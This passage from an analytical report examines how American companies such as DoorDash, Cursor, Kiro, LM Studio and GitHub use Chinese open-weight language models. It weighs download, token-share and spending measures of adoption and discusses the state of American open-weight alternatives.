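#### DoorDash

DoorDash told the committees that it had downloaded or tested models from six or more Chinese developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the company had made what it called "non-trivial" use of 25 families of Chinese models. DoorDash counted any family on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and running costs, so all 25 together could have cost as little as $125,000.

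DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. A single company's dependence on Chinese models can therefore vary widely from one use to another.

DoorDash's reasons are less clear than Airbnb's. Smalley reports that the three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The first two uses match Airbnb and the coding company Anysphere, so DoorDash presumably used at least one of its models for inventory. The chairmen's July letter gives general reasons why American companies adopt Chinese models, but those reasons come from the chairmen, not DoorDash.

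#### Cursor

Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (Rush, *A technical report on Composer 2*). It first continued the model's general training on text with an emphasis on code. It then used reinforcement learning in an environment that closely imitated Cursor, so the model practised with the tools it would later use. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the first phase was meant to improve the model's knowledge and latent coding ability, and the second its reasoning and performance on complete tasks.

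Anysphere could not have done this with Claude, because Anthropic does not release the weights. It could have trained a model from scratch, but Moonshot had already paid for Kimi K2.5's pretraining. Rush also reports that better results in the first phase led to better results after reinforcement learning, which is a reason to start with the strongest base model available.

Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, well above the 47.9 of Cursor's previous model, Composer 1.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Cursor charged $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a sixth of what Moonshot later charged for Kimi K3. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, also based on Kimi K2.5, came second on both time and cost per task in Artificial Analysis' comparison of coding agents.

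Cursor did not mention the Chinese base model in its launch post on 19 March, and the public learned of it only after an independent developer identified it. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Moonshot said in a public statement, quoted by Willison (2026), that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the American host Fireworks as part of "an authorized commercial partnership".

Anyone who counts only companies with Chinese models in their menus would have missed Cursor in March.

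#### Other cases

*China's Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises*, an opinion piece in the Chinese business publication Yicai Global, adds that Thomson Reuters built its own model on Qwen at a reported cost of $40 million. It also says that Lindy, an American company that makes AI assistants, switched from Anthropic to DeepSeek in June. Lindy's decision is stronger evidence of a preference for Chinese models than Posit's, because Lindy replaced an American supplier, whereas Posit kept its existing one and added another.

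People sometimes give reasons other than cost. According to The Wire China, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said in 2025 that his company had moved work from Amazon's Bedrock service to Kimi K2 because the model performed much better.

### Toolmakers that add them to a menu

Posit has more in common with other toolmakers than with Cursor or Airbnb. Amazon's programming tool Kiro added two Chinese models earlier in the year. Kaviani, in *MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5 are now in Kiro*, presents them as a wider choice of cost, speed and context length. Kiro charged a quarter of its standard credit rate for MiniMax M2.5 and half for GLM-5. Kaviani reports that MiniMax M2.5 scored 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Like Posit, Kaviani argues that Chinese models offer nearly the same quality for much less money. But this argument rests on a public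 benchmark, and open-weight models tend to look better on those than in real use.

Kiro described its support for the two models as experimental and ran them in Amazon's data centers in Virginia, with MiniMax M2.5 also available in Frankfurt. Administrators can decide which models their employees may use. Kiro also has an "Auto" setting that picks a model for the user. Kaviani does not say whether Auto includes the Chinese models, but if it does, some people use them without having chosen them.

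LM Studio, which makes software for running models, added Kimi K3 to its agent app Bionic on 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights. It added GLM 5.3 Flash a month later. Mendes emphasizes image input, a million-token context window and a price well below GLM 5.2's. LM Studio runs the cloud versions on servers in the United States under a zero data retention policy, and users can also run smaller models on their own computers. LM Studio designed Bionic for open models, so its choice shows which open models it considered worth offering, not that it preferred them to Claude.

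GitHub made Kimi K3 available on five of Copilot's paid plans, including those for large companies (GitHub, 2026). In the same weekly update, it announced an improved version of Microsoft's own coding model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. For a company that sells access to many models, a Chinese model is another product to offer.

| Company | What it did with Chinese models | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Posit | Listed them below a Claude default | Cost, speed, quality close to Claude's |
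| Kiro | Listed them as experimental | Cost, more choice |
| LM Studio | Listed them in an app for open models | Price, image input, long context |
| Airbnb | Customized Qwen for customer support | Speed and cost |
| DoorDash | Deployed 25 model families, one of them hard to replace | None published |
| Cursor | Trained its flagship model from Kimi K2.5 | A strong base for further training |

Most adopters who gave a reason mentioned cost. Customization matters only to the companies that built something of their own.

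The chairmen also attribute the low prices to state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing, which they say help Chinese laboratories sustain heavy losses. If so, customers of Moonshot's or Z.ai's own service may be paying less than the real cost. Subsidies explain less about the prices of American hosts. Baseten has to cover the cost of its own chips, so its price for GLM 5.2 includes no Chinese subsidy for computing. Its customers do benefit from training that somebody else paid for, and state support may have covered part of that cost.

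### Downloads, tokens and surveys

These cases show why companies adopt Chinese models but not how many do. Several measures track the scale of adoption, but each leaves out a large part of it.

According to the chairmen's report, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading site for open models, presumably Hugging Face. The figure compares open models only with each other and leaves out any use of Claude or GPT-6, which can't be downloaded. It also isn't broken down by country, and many of the downloaders are probably in China.

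Download counts don't measure use, either. An engineer at DoorDash who tries a model for an afternoon and deletes it adds one download, and a company that starts a new server every hour may download the same files each time. But Baseten can download Kimi K3 once and serve thousands of customers, and a Posit subscriber who uses Kimi K3 every day adds no downloads.

Token counts are closer to real use. OpenRouter, a model marketplace, publishes how many tokens each of its models handles. In December 2025, OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that Chinese open models had reached nearly 30% of use, according to Shah's *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025). *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the investment firm Wing VC, puts the share at about 61% by May 2026. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026)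 reports that the five most-used models in one week of July were all Chinese, from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai.

The December figure is probably a peak rather than an average, because Shah also gives proprietary models about 70%, and the two shares together would leave nothing for American or European open models. Even so, the growth since then is too large for this uncertainty to explain.

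However, the word "global" in Shah's headline is misleading, because OpenRouter counts only the requests that pass through it. Its customers are mainly developers who like to compare and switch between models, so they are likely to notice a lower price and act on it. Posit apparently buys directly from Anthropic and Baseten, so its subscribers' tokens would not appear in the count, whichever model they choose. Airbnb's tokens would not appear either, since its Qwen models run on servers it arranged itself.

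Token counts also measure how much text a model generates, which isn't the same as how much work it does. On Artificial Analysis' index, GLM 5.2 generated about 65% more tokens per task than GLM 5.1. If every GLM 5.1 user had switched to GLM 5.2 for the same jobs, Z.ai's token output on OpenRouter would have risen by about two thirds with no new customers.

Business surveys avoid some of these problems because companies answer them directly. CIO Dive cites a 2026 report by Databricks, a data platform that also hosts models, in which more than three quarters of companies used two or more families of language models. This fits what Posit did when it stopped relying on Claude alone. But a company that uses GPT and Claude also has two families, so the figure doesn't show how many use an open-weight model, let alone a Chinese one. It also counts a company that sends its second model one request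 a week the same as one that sends it half its work.

### Where the money goes

Chinese models are much cheaper, so they can have a large share of tokens without a large share of spending. Direct figures on spending are hard to find, but the OpenRouter data allow a rough estimate.

In December 2025, proprietary models handled about 70% of the tokens on OpenRouter. They usually cost more per token, so they must have accounted for more than 70% of spending there.

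The estimate for May 2026 is less certain. If Chinese models handled 61% of tokens and proprietary models handled the other 39%, proprietary models would have earned more if their tokens cost at least 1.6 times as much on average (61 / 39), which seems very likely. Wing VC puts the list price of GPT-5.5 at about twelve times that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and at that ratio proprietary models would have received 88% of the spending. The real share was probably lower, because some of the 39% belonged to American and European open models and not every proprietary model is as expensive as GPT-5.5. But it would fall below half only if the price difference were much smaller or proprietary models handled far fewer tokens.

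Spending outside OpenRouter is even harder to compare. Many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which adds to spending on proprietary models. Companies that run Chinese models themselves pay for chips and electricity, and a survey of AI budgets may not record that as spending on a Chinese model. IANS reports that Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had never paid a Chinese developer. A count of Moonshot's and Alibaba's American customers would leave out Airbnb and DoorDash, although Airbnb uses Qwen hundreds of thousands of times a day.

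Both results can be true because developers send much of their routine work to cheap Chinese models, while most of the money still goes to a few American companies for work that people consider difficult or important. Axios notes that most corporate AI work doesn't need the smartest model. Posit's August advice to start with the most expensive American model and then try cheaper ones would produce the same division.

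### The American open-weight alternatives

The chairmen concluded that the United States has no open-weight model that competes at the price and performance customers want. In the latest independent ranking they looked at, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) agrees that the open models from Meta, Google and Nvidia lag behind Chinese ones on coding, agentic work and general tests. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) had found in December 2025 that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, seemed to have caught up with or passed those from the rest of the world.

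The shortage is mostly of large models. Gemma 4, an American model, did as well as Qwen 3.5 on Couch's test of small models in May, and Posit chose Gemma. Google also released it under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets companies use and modify it commercially. But in August Posit had no American equivalent of Kimi K3 to offer people who would otherwise pay for Opus. Scientific American notes that OpenAI and Google keep their most capable models private. Releasing them would let any host compete for their customers.

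New American companies have less to lose. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released a tool for customizing other companies' open models, including eight versions of Qwen. It published its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, the same week Moonshot released Kimi K3. Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model by early December, but by Raschka's measure it was still about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

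A three-month delay matters because open models improve quickly and products update their model menus to keep up. Posit replaced GLM 5.2 with GLM 5.3 in less than four months. An American model that only matches a Chinese model from a few months earlier would have to be cheaper, faster or easier to get approved to be added to a menu. Easier approval may be its best chance, since some government agencies and contractors already can't use Chinese models.

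Chinese open weights may also become harder to get. Chirag Dekate, a Gartner analyst, told CIO Dive that companies should ask whether a model family will stay open, and pointed out that Alibaba had made its popular Qwen family proprietary earlier in 2026. Airbnb can keep running the Qwen models it has, but it may not be able to download their successors. That would give it a practical reason to reconsider American models, even if it had no security concerns.

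James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that he expects competition from China and from smaller American laboratories to push the leading companies into releasing more capable open models. Thinking Machines, one of the smaller American laboratories, released Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November, and Z.ai followed within about a week with GLM 5.4. According to Willison, both models use a looped design, which runs the same group of layers several times to get the effect of a deeper network without adding parameters. Neither model was on Posit's list on 1 December.
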